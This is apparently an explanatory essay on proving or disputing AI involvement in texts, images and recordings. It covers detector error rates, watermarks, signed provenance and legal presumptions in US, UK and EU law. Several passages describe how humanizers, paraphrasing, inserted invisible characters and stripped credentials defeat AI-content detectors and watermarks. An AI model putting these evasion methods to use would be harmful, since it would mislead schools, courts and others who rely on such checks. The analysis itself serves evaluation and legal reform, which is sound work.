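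All these figures come from old texts, because only old texts are certain to have been written by people. When Karr and colleagues tested abstracts from 2023–25, Pangram flagged 15% and GPTZero 9%. Nobody knows how many of those flags were mistakes. Pangram flagged 27% of the theology abstracts and 2% of the chemistry ones, which could mean that theologians use AI more or that their own writing is more like AI text.

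Human readers are usually weaker evidence than the best software. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that frequent users judge AI text accurately. Fortune (2025) notes that this expertise is not widespread. The admissions officers in Isley and colleagues' study did better than chance, but GPTZero flagged only 68% of the essays they judged AI-made. Half the essays were probably AI-made, so an officer's judgment that an essay was AI-made had a likelihood ratio of about 2.

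### What weakens a detector's result

A student who expects to be checked by a detector can run AI text through a "humanizer", which rewrites it so that detectors classify it as human. Jabarian and Imas tried one called StealthGPT. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages, while GPTZero missed around half or more in most categories. A year later, Karr and colleagues tried another, Undetectable AI, and both detectors missed more than 96% of the rewritten AI abstracts. When detectors miss this much, a clean result is about as common for humanized text as for human text, so it is not evidence that a person who may have used such a tool wrote the text themselves.

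Humanizers can also leave evidence by altering details in a text. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) examined 11 commercial humanizers and found that each changed or dropped a number, date, name or quotation in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained one. A garbled quotation may be easier to explain to a disciplinary panel than a software score, although people misquote too.

Detectors also struggle with undisguised text from newer models. The same paper reports AUCs of 0.37 and 0.39 for two free detectors on federal agency text that 2026 models had restyled. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random AI item higher than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and both detectors did worse.

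Altering human-written text can make detectors wrongly flag it as AI-generated. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) set several free detectors to wrongly flag 1% of human documents, then altered the documents. One version of Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20% of them after paraphrasing, and Binoculars flagged 62% after invisible characters were inserted. Such characters can also slip in when someone copies text from a web page.

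Mixed authorship is harder to deal with because a correct flag may not settle the dispute. Karr and colleagues had an AI model improve the wording of some existing abstracts and write new ones from the full articles. For the 2023–25 papers, Pangram flagged 80% of the improved abstracts and 97% of the new ones. The flag is therefore good evidence that AI affected the wording, but its likelihood ratio for "AI wrote this" against "AI polished this" is only 1.2. If a university allows polishing, the flag is weak evidence that someone broke its rules.

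Repeated testing makes a false positive more likely. Each applicant in Isley and colleagues' data submitted five essays. On GPTZero's loosest setting, the false positive rate for essays from 2020 was 1.4%, but 6.4% of applicants had at least one flagged essay. A student who hands in 40 pieces of honest work over a degree has about a one in three chance of being wrongly flagged at least once by a detector with a 1% false positive rate. The ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet* reports that Turnitin, whose software many universities use, acknowledged in 2023 that it wrongly flagged 4% of sentences. If those errors were independent, a 50-sentence essay written by a human would have an 87% chance of containing at least one flagged sentence.

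An accuser can also try several detectors and report whichever one flags the essay. The table gives the probability that a flagged item is AI-made in this and other situations, starting from the detector that catches 95% of AI-made items and wrongly flags 1% of human-made ones.

| Situation | Likelihood ratio | 1% of items AI-made | 5% AI-made | 30% AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test, as described | 95 | 49% | 83% | 98% |
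| A flag from any of three such detectors | 34 | 25% | 64% | 94% |
| Paraphrasing raises the false positive rate to 20% | 4.75 | 5% | 20% | 67% |
| Humanizers cut the share caught to 4% | 4 | 4% | 17% | 63% |

The second row assumes that the three detectors make unrelated mistakes. Real detectors probably share some mistakes because they all measure style, so two flags are weaker evidence than the product of their likelihood ratios suggests. Detectors also disagree about many texts. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, a 2025 study of news articles, Pangram labelled 500 articles as AI-made, and GPTZero labelled 108 of those as human.

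### Images, recordings and video

Detectors for images and recordings look for statistical traces of the generating process, such as regular patterns in fine texture or lips that do not quite match the sound. Different generators leave different traces, so a detector trained on older fakes can miss newer ones.

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected material that social media users and journalists had flagged as suspicious in 2024: 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images. The AUC of free detectors that had scored almost perfectly on academic test sets fell by 45% to 50% on this material. The best commercial products correctly classified 78% of the videos, 82% of the images and 89% of the audio. The audio figure is probably too high, because the researchers used commercial audio detectors to help decide which difficult clips were fake. Background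 music, which forgers often add, made the audio detectors miss more fakes.

For *DF26* (2026), Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues used seven recent video generators to make 2,420 clips of people speaking in public. They tested nine detectors on these clips and 271 real ones. The detectors had been trained on a face-manipulation dataset published in 2019. The best reached an AUC of 0.70, and most were close to guessing. Training one of them on clips from a single newer generator raised its AUC to at least 0.93 on three commercial generators that weren't in its training data, but training it on clips from a different generator made it slightly worse on average. An expert who relies on a detector should therefore know what its makers trained it on, and when.

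Commercial image detectors differ mainly in how readily they flag an image as fake. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 79 fakes and 21 real images, all chosen to be difficult. Neural Defend caught 99% of the fakes but wrongly flagged three real images, and Reality Defender caught 84% and wrongly flagged two. The other three flagged no real images but caught only 25% to 35% of the fakes. If Sightengine, which caught the fewest, did not flag an image, a 50% probability that the image was fake would fall only to 43%. Because the test included just 21 real images, a detector that flagged none of them could still have a false positive rate of about 13%.

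A general-purpose chatbot is no substitute for a detector. One of the seven general AI models in the same test labelled all 21 real images fake. When a writer quoted in the ABA Journal asked ChatGPT about a passage written before ChatGPT's release, it estimated a 60% to 80% chance that AI had written the passage.

People watching the DF26 clips without sound correctly identified 76% of the real ones and 53% of the fakes. They were therefore about 2.2 times as likely to call a fake clip fake as a real one, a likelihood ratio of 2.2. They called clips from one generator fake about as often as real clips, although three of the detectors did fairly well on that generator.

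Voices matter more in court, because American judges often accept a witness who recognises the speaker. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which listeners judged a cloned voice to belong to the real speaker about 80% of the time. They were right about 60% of the time when asked whether a voice was AI-generated. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), which used 16 excerpts of scam calls, listeners scored below chance. These results support Mitchell's objection that a clone could fool the voice witness in *Khalilian*.

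According to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026), the main public test sets for audio detectors contain no fakes from the speech generators released in 2024 and 2025. A detector's good score on those sets is therefore little evidence that it can correctly classify a voicemail from this year.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a signal that the generator puts into its output. In a simple scheme for text, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves at each word, and the model slightly favours one half. A person who does not know the key will pick from the favoured half about 100 times in 200 words. If 140 words come from that half, the odds against this happening by chance are more than ten million to one. Google's SynthID uses a related method for text and hides comparable signals in pictures and sound.

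A watermark is much stronger evidence than a style score, because its false positive rate can be calculated mathematically and doesn't depend on how a particular person writes. A positive result shows that at least part of the item came out of a marked generator, but not who used the generator or how much of the item it changed. Retouching a genuine photograph with a marked editing tool may leave a watermark on a picture of a real event, and someone could do this on purpose to discredit the photograph.

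A missing watermark proves much less than a detected one. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that watermarking is voluntary for companies and gives no protection against generators that don't use it. Anyone can run such a generator on their own computer. Thorough paraphrasing also removes a text watermark, and a short factual answer may give the model too little choice of words to embed one. If a third of AI images carried a mark that survived until the trial, finding no mark would lower a 50% probability of AI involvement only to 40%. Laws requiring marks could make a missing mark stronger evidence if most generators then added them.

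### Signed provenance

Provenance standards record where a file came from. The best known comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose signed records are called Content Credentials. A camera or editing program computes a short fingerprint of the file, adds statements such as the time and the edits made, and signs the fingerprint and statements with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature against a public certificate. If someone later alters the file, the fingerprint no longer matches.

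A valid signature on a file's provenance record shows that whoever held the key signed the record's statements about that exact file. An opponent who says that a forger attached the record to a synthetic image has to explain how the forger got a key, or what else went wrong. For example, someone could have pointed a signing camera at a screen and produced a signed photograph of a fake. The signature also cannot rule out a staged scene. AI companies can sign their output as AI-made, and such a credential is strong evidence against a person who claims to have taken the picture.

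A broken signature shows only that the file changed after signing, which may mean forgery or cropping in a program that does not support the standard. A missing signature currently proves very little, because many devices do not sign files, and a screenshot or an upload can strip the credentials from a file that had them. If courts treated unsigned photographs as suspect, they would mostly penalise people with older phones.

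### Files, drafts and logs

Ordinary records are often better evidence than any detector's result. The original file on the phone that recorded it includes the time, device model and settings, and the phone's storage may show which program created it. A copy sent through a messaging app is usually compressed and lacks these details. A phone company's log can show which line made a call, but not who was speaking.

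Chandra and colleagues relied on this kind of tracing to decide which of their items were fake. They looked for each item's original source, compared clips with full-length recordings and consulted fact-checkers' reports. The team's leader rechecked a tenth of the items and reversed a colleague's choice between real and fake in 2.1% of the videos, 0.6% of the audio and none of the images. This is far better than the best commercial software did on the same material. However, the team left out items whose origin it could not establish, and those are the ones most likely to end up in court. It also found that nobody can tell a highly skilled human impersonator from a synthetic voice by listening, so a party who shows that a recording is not his own voice has not shown that AI was involved.

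The version history of a written work can show the text growing over several days, with false starts and corrections. A single paste of 1,500 words suggests AI involvement, although many people draft in one program and submit from another. Karr and colleagues recommend considering drafts and revision histories together with the author's own explanation, and treating a detector score as weak evidence. The explanation can help because someone who wrote an argument can normally say why a paragraph is there.

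The most direct evidence is a log from the AI service. If an account received a 300-word passage on Tuesday and the same passage appears in an essay submitted on Wednesday, the match is almost certainly not a coincidence. It doesn't establish who was using the account. The prompts usually show whether the person had first given the service their own text to correct. A missing log from one company proves little, since the person may have used another service or a model on their own computer, and companies delete old records.

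All of these records can be forged, and free tools can rewrite the date in a file. A record is more convincing if a third party with no interest in the outcome kept it from the start. A student can create a false history by editing a document on her own laptop, but she can't as easily alter the copies on a server that the university or the software company controls.

### Detector results before regulators and courts

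People who use detectors mostly learn their accuracy from the companies that sell them. Workado, an American company, advertised its text detector as more than 98% accurate across all types of text from generative AI programs such as ChatGPT, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission brought a complaint alleging that Workado had trained or tuned the model to classify only academic writing, while selling it to people who wanted to check other kinds of text. The product "did no better than a coin toss", according to an official quoted in the FTC's announcement.

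Workado settled, and the commissioners approved the final order 3–0. The FTC order bars the company from making claims about the effectiveness of any AI detector unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time, and requires it to keep that evidence. The company must also email eligible customers about the settlement and file compliance reports. The order binds only Workado and does not decide whether detector results are admissible in court, but the allegation suggests a question any opponent can ask, which is whether anyone tested the software on the kind of material in dispute.

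Even a true accuracy figure can mislead. In VendorBench-100, 79 of the 100 images were fake, so a program that called every image fake would be 79% accurate. The useful figures are the share of fakes caught and the false positive rate, measured with the same software version and cut-off score that the expert used.

Federal judges in the United States already ask for something close to this. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), they consider whether anyone has tested an expert's method, what its known error rate is and whether the relevant specialists accept it. Some states, including Washington, use general acceptance as the main test, and the *Puloka* court excluded the AI-enhanced video on that ground. A commercial detector whose maker will not reveal how it works could fail either test, and published research does not always help. Chandra and colleagues name the companies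 whose products they tested, but their contracts barred them from revealing which results belonged to which company, so a judge cannot learn from their study which product was right about 78% of the videos.

Few courts have ruled on detector scores. Most of the known cases are students' lawsuits against schools and universities. GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026), a list kept by a commercial website, reports that each decision so far has depended on whether the procedure was fair, and that none has ruled on the technology itself. A university can therefore win such a case without a court finding its detector reliable.

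## Existing presumptions about how something was made or decided

Disputes in which one side could not see how something was made are much older than generative AI. A bank does not watch its customer sign a cheque, and a drug company cannot see inside a rival's factory. Legislators and judges dealt with these problems one at a time, and some of their solutions suit disputes about AI involvement better than others.

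### Signatures, seals and time stamps

In American commercial law, a person sued on a cheque or promissory note may claim that someone else signed it. Section 3-308 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states enact, treats every signature as admitted unless the defendant specifically denies it in the pleadings, the written statements that open a lawsuit. If the defendant denies it, the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 3-308* leaves the burden of establishing the signature on the party relying on it, but presumes the signature is authentic.

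Under the Code's official commentary, the presumption disappears once the defendant produces evidence that could support a finding of forgery. This makes it Thayer's kind of presumption. It protects the holder of a cheque when the defendant merely denies the signature, but not when the evidence is evenly balanced. A similar rule for recordings would have defeated Burnley's objection, because he suggested that the voice was a clone but declined to swear that it was not his.

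The commentary justifies the presumption because forged signatures are rare and the defendant usually has better access to the evidence. If a court extends the rule to recordings, cheap voice cloning weakens the first reason. The second still holds when the recording is supposedly of the opponent, who knows whether he made the call. The Code drops the presumption in a claim against a signer who has died or become incompetent by the time of trial, when perhaps nobody on the defending side knows whether the signature is genuine. A rule for recordings could make the same exception, for example when a widow is confronted with a voicemail in her late husband's voice.

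The European Union's 2014 eIDAS Regulation on electronic identification attaches presumptions to certified technology. If a company puts a qualified electronic seal on a file, courts must presume that the data are intact and that their origin is correct. A qualified electronic time stamp creates a presumption that its date and time are accurate and that the data have not changed since. A company can make a qualified seal only with a certified device and a certificate from a provider under government supervision. An opponent can rebut the presumption, perhaps by showing that someone stole the signing key, but the regulation does not specify how much proof is needed.

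A camera's Content Credentials will rarely meet these conditions, so they will rarely create a presumption, although a court may not reject a seal merely because it is unqualified. Even a qualified seal proves little about AI involvement, because "origin" means the organisation that sealed the file. If a newspaper sealed a synthetic picture, the court would presume only that the picture came from the newspaper. Time stamps are more useful to writers accused of using AI. A stamp from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, nearly rules out a chatbot, and drafts stamped before an accusation at least show that the writer did not invent them afterwards.

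### Products of a secret process

The closest analogue to a dispute about AI involvement is in patent law. A patent can cover a method of making something, and two factories may make the same chemical by different methods. The patent owner can buy and analyse a rival's product but cannot see how the rival made it, just as a teacher can read an essay but did not see the student write it.

Congress dealt with this problem in 1988 by adding section 295 to the patent statute. Before the burden moves, according to the text in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Presumption* (2021), the court has to make two findings:

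- **Likelihood:** there is a substantial likelihood that the rival made the product by the patented process.
- **Effort:** the patent owner made a reasonable effort to find out which process the rival actually used, and could not.

The court then presumes that the rival used the patented process. The statute, given in full in OpenJurist's *35 USC 295*, places "the burden of establishing that the product was not made by the process" on the party who denies that the process was used. This is Morgan's kind of presumption, so a manufacturer that produces some evidence of a different process still loses if the court finds the evidence evenly balanced.

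A "substantial likelihood" must mean less than proof, since a patent owner who had already shown that infringement was more likely than not would hardly need the presumption. Useful evidence might include a chemical residue in the product or the absence of any other affordable method. A reasonable effort would normally mean asking the manufacturer and using whatever disclosure orders the court can make, though this may achieve nothing if the factory is abroad.

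Patent owners seldom use the rule. IPWatchdog's *Section 295's Potent but Overlooked Remedy in Process Patent Cases* (2020) found only 47 decisions citing it on the legal database Westlaw, and attributed this partly to the work needed to establish the conditions. But some owners have succeeded in shifting the burden of proof. JD Supra's *Burden shifted to accused infringer* describes a dispute over a process that used a catalyst within a certain range of quantities. The finished product may reveal little about how much catalyst was used, and the judge ordered the alleged infringer to prove that it had used a different process.

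Article 34 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, similarly requires members to presume use of the patented process in at least one of two situations. One is that the product is new, since a product that nobody made before the patent probably came from the patented process. The other closely resembles section 295. Article 34 also requires courts to consider the defendant's legitimate interest in protecting its manufacturing secrets, so a court can demand proof without making the manufacturer's process public. Courts could give the same protection to a company that refuses to explain a screening program because the code is confidential, and the company would then have less excuse for refusing.

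The two conditions apply easily to disputes about AI. A loan applicant might meet the likelihood condition by showing that the lender refused her 40 seconds after she applied at three in the morning. She would meet the effort condition by asking the lender who made the decision and getting no useful answer. The lender would then have to prove that an employee made the decision. If one did, the lender could prove it from its logs.

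The same rule would be dangerous for honest students. When AI wrote only 1% of 10,000 essays, a flag from the imaginary detector left a 49% probability of AI use, which falls short of the preponderance standard but might well count as a substantial likelihood. If the university also asked for drafts and learned nothing from them, all 99 honest students the detector flagged would have to prove they did not use AI, and any without good records would lose.

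The patent rule avoids this problem because a manufacturer knows its own process and normally has production records. Under section 295, courts need not consider why the patent owner failed to find out how the rival made the product. The reason hardly matters for a factory, but it matters a great deal in disputes about AI, where the accuser may be unable to find out because a lender conceals its logs or because a student wrote in a notebook. A version of section 295 for AI would also need to require that the accused party has records or would ordinarily have kept them.

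### Computers presumed to work

Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, English criminal courts could not admit a statement in a computer-produced document unless the party relying on it showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the accuracy of the contents. The Law Commission, the law reform body for England and Wales, recommended repealing the section in 1997, and Parliament repealed it. Courts now apply a common law presumption instead. IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) quotes the Commission's wording of it: courts presume that "mechanical instruments", which include computers, were in order at the time unless there is evidence to the contrary.

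The presumption that a computer was working correctly is supposed to be easy to rebut. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), once a party shows that the software may not have been working correctly, the burden returns to whoever relies on it. Mason, in *The presumption that computers are reliable*, adds that a prosecutor must then meet the criminal standard.

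The Post Office prosecutions showed how little that helped. The Post Office used Fujitsu's Horizon accounting software in its branches. When Horizon reported that money was missing, the Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches, for theft or false accounting. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* counts more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015, and reports that the Post Office had lobbied for the repeal of section 69. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained bugs that could create false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

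The sub-postmasters could not rebut the presumption because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the fault records. Seema Misra repeatedly sought Horizon data before her trial in 2010, did not get what her expert needed, and went to prison while pregnant. A defendant needs a reason to suspect a fault before a court will order extensive disclosure, but that reason is often in the records she is seeking.

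The presumption also rests on a system's general reliability, whereas the dispute is about whether a particular result is correct. Suppose that in one month a system wrongly reports a shortfall at 5 of 10,000 branches, and correctly reports one at another 5, where sub-postmasters have stolen money. The system is right about 99.95% of branches, yet half of the shortfalls it reports are false. Only reported shortfalls reach a court, and in those cases the presumption would be badly wrong.

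The government instead blames the convictions on deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence, as DIGIT reported, and argues that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. This is a fair objection to simply restoring section 69. A Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution at Misra's trial, so the jury heard evidence that the system was reliable. Section 69 had also not been demanding in practice. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills were working. If an employee's routine assurance can discharge the burden, moving it achieves little without disclosure of known faults.

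Ministers were slow to reconsider the presumption. The government had asked experts for recommendations by 2020, yet in May 2022 a minister answered that there were "no plans to review the presumption", according to Parallel Parliament's *Admissibility of Evidence* (2022). The Ministry of Justice issued a call for evidence in January 2025, which closed that April. It proposed to cover evidence generated by software, including AI output, and to exclude material that a device merely records, such as text messages, photographs and video. A reform on those terms would not affect a recording that someone calls a deepfake, but it would affect an AI detector's score, because the ministry listed plagiarism detection software as an example of what it proposed to cover.

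Several respondents wanted to reverse the presumption. PROBabLE Futures (2025), an academic project on AI in criminal justice, proposed making prosecutors and software developers prove reliability, with three tiers of scrutiny. Thimbleby, in *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, would add accreditation for developers, certifiers, police and expert witnesses. He also expects insurers to help fill the gap between the reliability courts want and what manufacturers provide.

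PROBabLE Futures also wants prosecutors to acknowledge that the errors of probabilistic technology can be evidence in the defendant's favour. This matters because an AI system can work as designed and still be wrong. A detector with a 1% false positive rate will flag some honest essays even when nothing has malfunctioned, so proof that it was "operating properly" does not help to decide who wrote a flagged essay.

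Members of the House of Lords then tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. An amendment debated in February 2026 would have required prosecutors to reasonably demonstrate that their hardware and software were reliable (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). JUSTICE, a law reform charity, supported the change partly because of AI and deepfakes (JUSTICE, *Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026).

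Baroness Chakrabarti brought back a narrower version in March. It would have abolished the presumption but still admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged, or that the court thought nobody could reasonably challenge. For other computer evidence, the court would have had to be reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Prosecutors would not have had to prove that every speed camera worked, but a defendant in Misra's position could have made the Post Office show that its computer evidence was reliable.

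Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who campaigned for the sub-postmasters, cited a letter from the minister about other countries. In France, parties must show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and in Germany systems must meet formal test protocols. In the debate published by Parallel Parliament, he said the criminal courts in those countries "have not ground to a halt". Baroness Kidron asked how anyone could contest a computer's output "without having proper access to the system from which the evidence emerged". Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the minister promised to work through procedural rules.

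Those rules are likely to do much less. In May 2026 the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes them, approved draft amendments for ministers to discuss with the peers, and discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked, according to its *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026). The drafts concern compliance with existing hearsay law, which includes a requirement to prove the accuracy of information that a person supplied to a machine. That would cover a clerk's typing error but not a software bug. Even this change is missing from the committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, so the presumption remains unchanged after the Horizon scandal.

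### Unexplained pay

European equality law takes the opposite approach to opaque systems. In *Danfoss* (C-109/88), which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 1989, a Danish union challenged an employer's pay supplements for flexibility, training and seniority. Workers on the same grade received the same basic pay, but the union's figures for 157 workers showed that men earned 6.85% more than women on average. Employees knew the total they received but not how much each criterion had contributed.

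The court held that when a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a woman shows that women earn less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer has to prove that its practice does not discriminate. The burden shifts only if both conditions are met. The employer can rebut the inference by explaining how it applied its criteria. It could reward seniority without special justification, but if it rewarded "flexibility", meaning good work, and women systematically fared worse, the court would conclude that it had misapplied the criterion.

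*Danfoss* suits automated decisions because the claimant doesn't have to understand the system. Someone who suspects a recruitment program of discrimination can compare its results without seeing the code. But a single rejected applicant does not have the other applicants' results. In *Meister* (2012), the same court held that a rejected applicant has no right to know whom the employer hired, although a refusal to disclose anything can count towards an inference of discrimination. In pay cases, the EU's 2023 Pay Transparency Directive goes further and requires an employer that has not met its transparency duties to disprove discrimination, unless the failure was clearly unintentional and minor.

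Under these rules, the employer is answerable for the pay gap whether software or a manager made the decision, so nobody has to prove AI involvement. When the complaint is about the outcome, this is a considerable advantage over any rule that depends on how the decision was made.

### Disclosure backed by a presumption

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) gives claimants a right to evidence and penalizes defendants who withhold it. It makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault for defective products, including software and therefore AI systems. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which requires the injured person to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link, with no comparable help. A directive does not by itself impose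 duties on private companies, so claimants in a state that misses the deadline will have to wait for its legislation.

Suppose the software in an insulin pump gives a patient an overdose. Under Article 9, the patient has to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, and the court can then order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form people can understand, rather than as millions of lines of raw logs. The manufacturer has a matching right to evidence from the patient.

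Article 10 leaves the burden of persuasion on the patient to begin with, but the court must presume that the pump was defective if any of the following is true:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that it had to disclose under Article 9.
- The patient shows that the pump breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The patient shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage.

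The court presumes the causal link when the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the patient shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The presumption for complex cases helps claimants more in countries with a higher standard of proof. If "likely" means more likely than not, the presumption adds almost nothing where that is already the civil standard. In Germany, where a civil judge generally has to be fully convinced, it could decide many cases.

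The penalty for non-disclosure doesn't apply to a company that never recorded what its software did, because Article 9 covers only evidence at the manufacturer's disposal. By the logic of Parisi and colleagues' dashcam example, some companies will respond by recording less. The presumption from breach of a safety requirement partly solves this problem if the law requires the product to keep logs in order to prevent the harm that occurred.

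The directive also covers only certain harms, mainly death, injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data. Someone wrongly refused a loan by a program has lost only money and cannot use these presumptions. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, which could have covered more of these losses. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume a breach of duty if the defendant refused. Courts could also have presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI's output once the claimant had shown the fault and a reasonable likelihood that it influenced the output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

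Even that proposal would not have presumed AI involvement. The claimant still had to show that an AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, had caused the damage. The proposal's recitals excluded harm from human decisions in which an AI system had only provided advice. A lender could therefore have avoided the presumption by arguing that an employee had made the decision, and the applicant could not see whether that was true.

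### Claims about one's own product

American advertising law avoids some of these difficulties by requiring proof in advance. Since a 1972 decision involving the drug company Pfizer, the Federal Trade Commission has required advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it. Making the claim without that basis is unlawful, so the FTC need not prove that the claim is false. In court, the advertiser must identify the evidence it relied on, and the FTC must then prove that the evidence was inadequate. The FTC's complaint about Workado's claim of 98% accuracy was based on this requirement.

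The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a similar rule for investment advisers. They may not advertise a material fact without a reasonable basis to believe they can substantiate it on demand. In March 2024 the SEC settled cases against two advisers that had exaggerated their use of AI. Delphia had claimed that it used machine learning on its clients' data to choose investments, but it had no such system. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser and could not support the claim. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000.

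A company may claim AI involvement when there was little or none, and this can be hard for outsiders to check because a customer who sees only the result may not know whether software or a person produced it. In 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with telling investors that AI completed purchases when contractors in the Philippines were doing so by hand. Because this is a criminal fraud case, prosecutors must prove the deception beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a regulator enforcing a substantiation rule can start by asking for the company's evidence.

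The same duty applies to a business that advertises the *absence* of AI. A publisher that sells novels as "written entirely by humans" would need evidence of how its authors worked before it printed the label, and a lender that promises a person reads every application would need records showing this. These businesses chose to make their claims, so it is fairer to expect records from them than from a student who only handed in an essay. An applicant who doubts the lender's promise can complain to the FTC, but the FTC Act does not let private individuals sue to enforce the rule.

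## Recordings and documents challenged as deepfakes

American law does not presume that a recording is genuine, although it does presume this of a signature on a cheque. But the effect is often much the same, because the party offering a recording has to show so little that the opponent has no chance of excluding it without a specific reason to doubt it.

### The threshold for admission

Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a proponent needs only "evidence sufficient to support a finding" of authenticity. Suppose a landlord offers a threatening voicemail and says a tenant left it. Rule 901(b) lists examples of sufficient evidence, including an opinion from someone who knows the voice, or contents that few other people could have supplied. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could believe the landlord. If so, the jurors hear the voicemail along with the tenant's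 evidence against it, and decide whether the tenant left it.

The judge has this limited role because authentication falls under Rule 104(b). Most other preliminary questions, such as whether an expert's method is reliable, fall under Rule 104(a), which requires the proponent to persuade the judge. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) traces both standards to the U.S. Supreme Court. *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987) requires a preponderance of the evidence under Rule 104(a), while *Huddleston v. United States* (1988) requires only enough evidence for a jury to reasonably find the fact under Rule 104(b).

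The two standards give different results when the judge has doubts. A judge may think the voicemail has only a 30% chance of being genuine, but accept that reasonable jurors could believe the witness who recognised the voice. The jury would then hear the voicemail under Rule 104(b), but the judge would exclude it under Rule 104(a).

Recognising a voice satisfies the lower standard but may prove very little. In the experiment on cloned voices described earlier, listeners mistook a clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time. Even if they always recognised a genuine recording, recognition would be only 1.25 times as likely with a genuine recording as with a clone. That would raise the judge's estimate that the recording is genuine from 30% to about 35%.

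Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee that advises on these rules. In May 2026 the committee proposed writing the preponderance standard into the text of Rule 104(a) and simplifying Rule 104(b). The new sentence in Rule 104(a) would apply only where the rules do not provide otherwise, and Rule 901(a) sets its own standard, so the threshold for recordings would probably not change.

### Tapes, digital photographs and social media pages

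Some judges have wanted a stricter test for each new kind of recording. For tapes, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit adopted a list of factors in *United States v. McMillan* (1974) that required the proponent to show, among other things, that the operator was competent, that nobody had altered the recording, and how it had been preserved. Iowa's courts declined to adopt the list in 1978. The Iowa Court of Appeals (2024) refused again when a defendant wanted it applied to altered audio and video files, repeating that "the foundational bar is low". Hruska (2026), writing in the *Drake Law Review* about social media evidence in Iowa, describes the proponent's burden as not high.

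California courts disagreed for a time about how much proof of authenticity digital photographs needed. In *People v. Beckley* (2010), an appeals court held that prosecutors should not have used a picture from a MySpace page without evidence that nobody had faked it. Four years later, in *People v. Goldsmith*, a case about a red-light camera, the state's supreme court declined to require stronger proof for digital images merely because someone could in theory manipulate them.

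Maryland was strict at first about admitting social media pages as evidence. In *Griffin v. State* (2011), prosecutors in a murder case used a MySpace page to show that the defendant's girlfriend had threatened a witness. The page had her photograph and date of birth, but the state's highest court ordered a new trial because somebody else could have created it. The court suggested that prosecutors could ask the woman whether she had created the page, search her computer or get records from the website.

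Texas took the opposite view in *Tienda v. State* (2012), also a murder case. The MySpace pages included photographs of the defendant and his tattoos, and comments about the shooting and his electronic monitor. The court accepted that someone could have invented all this to frame him, but left that possibility to the jury. Maryland's court also adopted the reasonable-jury test in *Sublet v. State* (2015). It approved the use of messages in two of the three cases before it, but upheld the exclusion of Facebook pages in the third because the account's owner denied writing some of the posts and said that other people had her password.

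Most courts demand more than a bare possibility of forgery because that possibility does not help distinguish forged items from genuine ones. Anyone could have faked any MySpace page, so the argument applies equally to forged and genuine pages and has a likelihood ratio of one. A court that accepted it would also have to exclude paper letters. The password in *Sublet* was different because it concerned one particular account.

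Courts have applied this reasoning to deepfakes, according to papers prepared for the May 2026 meeting of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). In *People v. Gonzales* (2019), a Colorado court wrote that falsification is always possible, but that this does not justify restrictive rules where nobody plausibly claims alteration. In *Mooney v. State* (2024), which discussed deepfakes directly, Maryland's highest court held that a proponent does not have to rule out every possibility inconsistent with authenticity.

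*Tienda* also relied on how hard it would have been for an impostor to supply so many personal details. That reasoning is weaker now, because an acquaintance who has photographs of somebody's tattoos and bedroom can give them to a video generator.

### Claims without evidence

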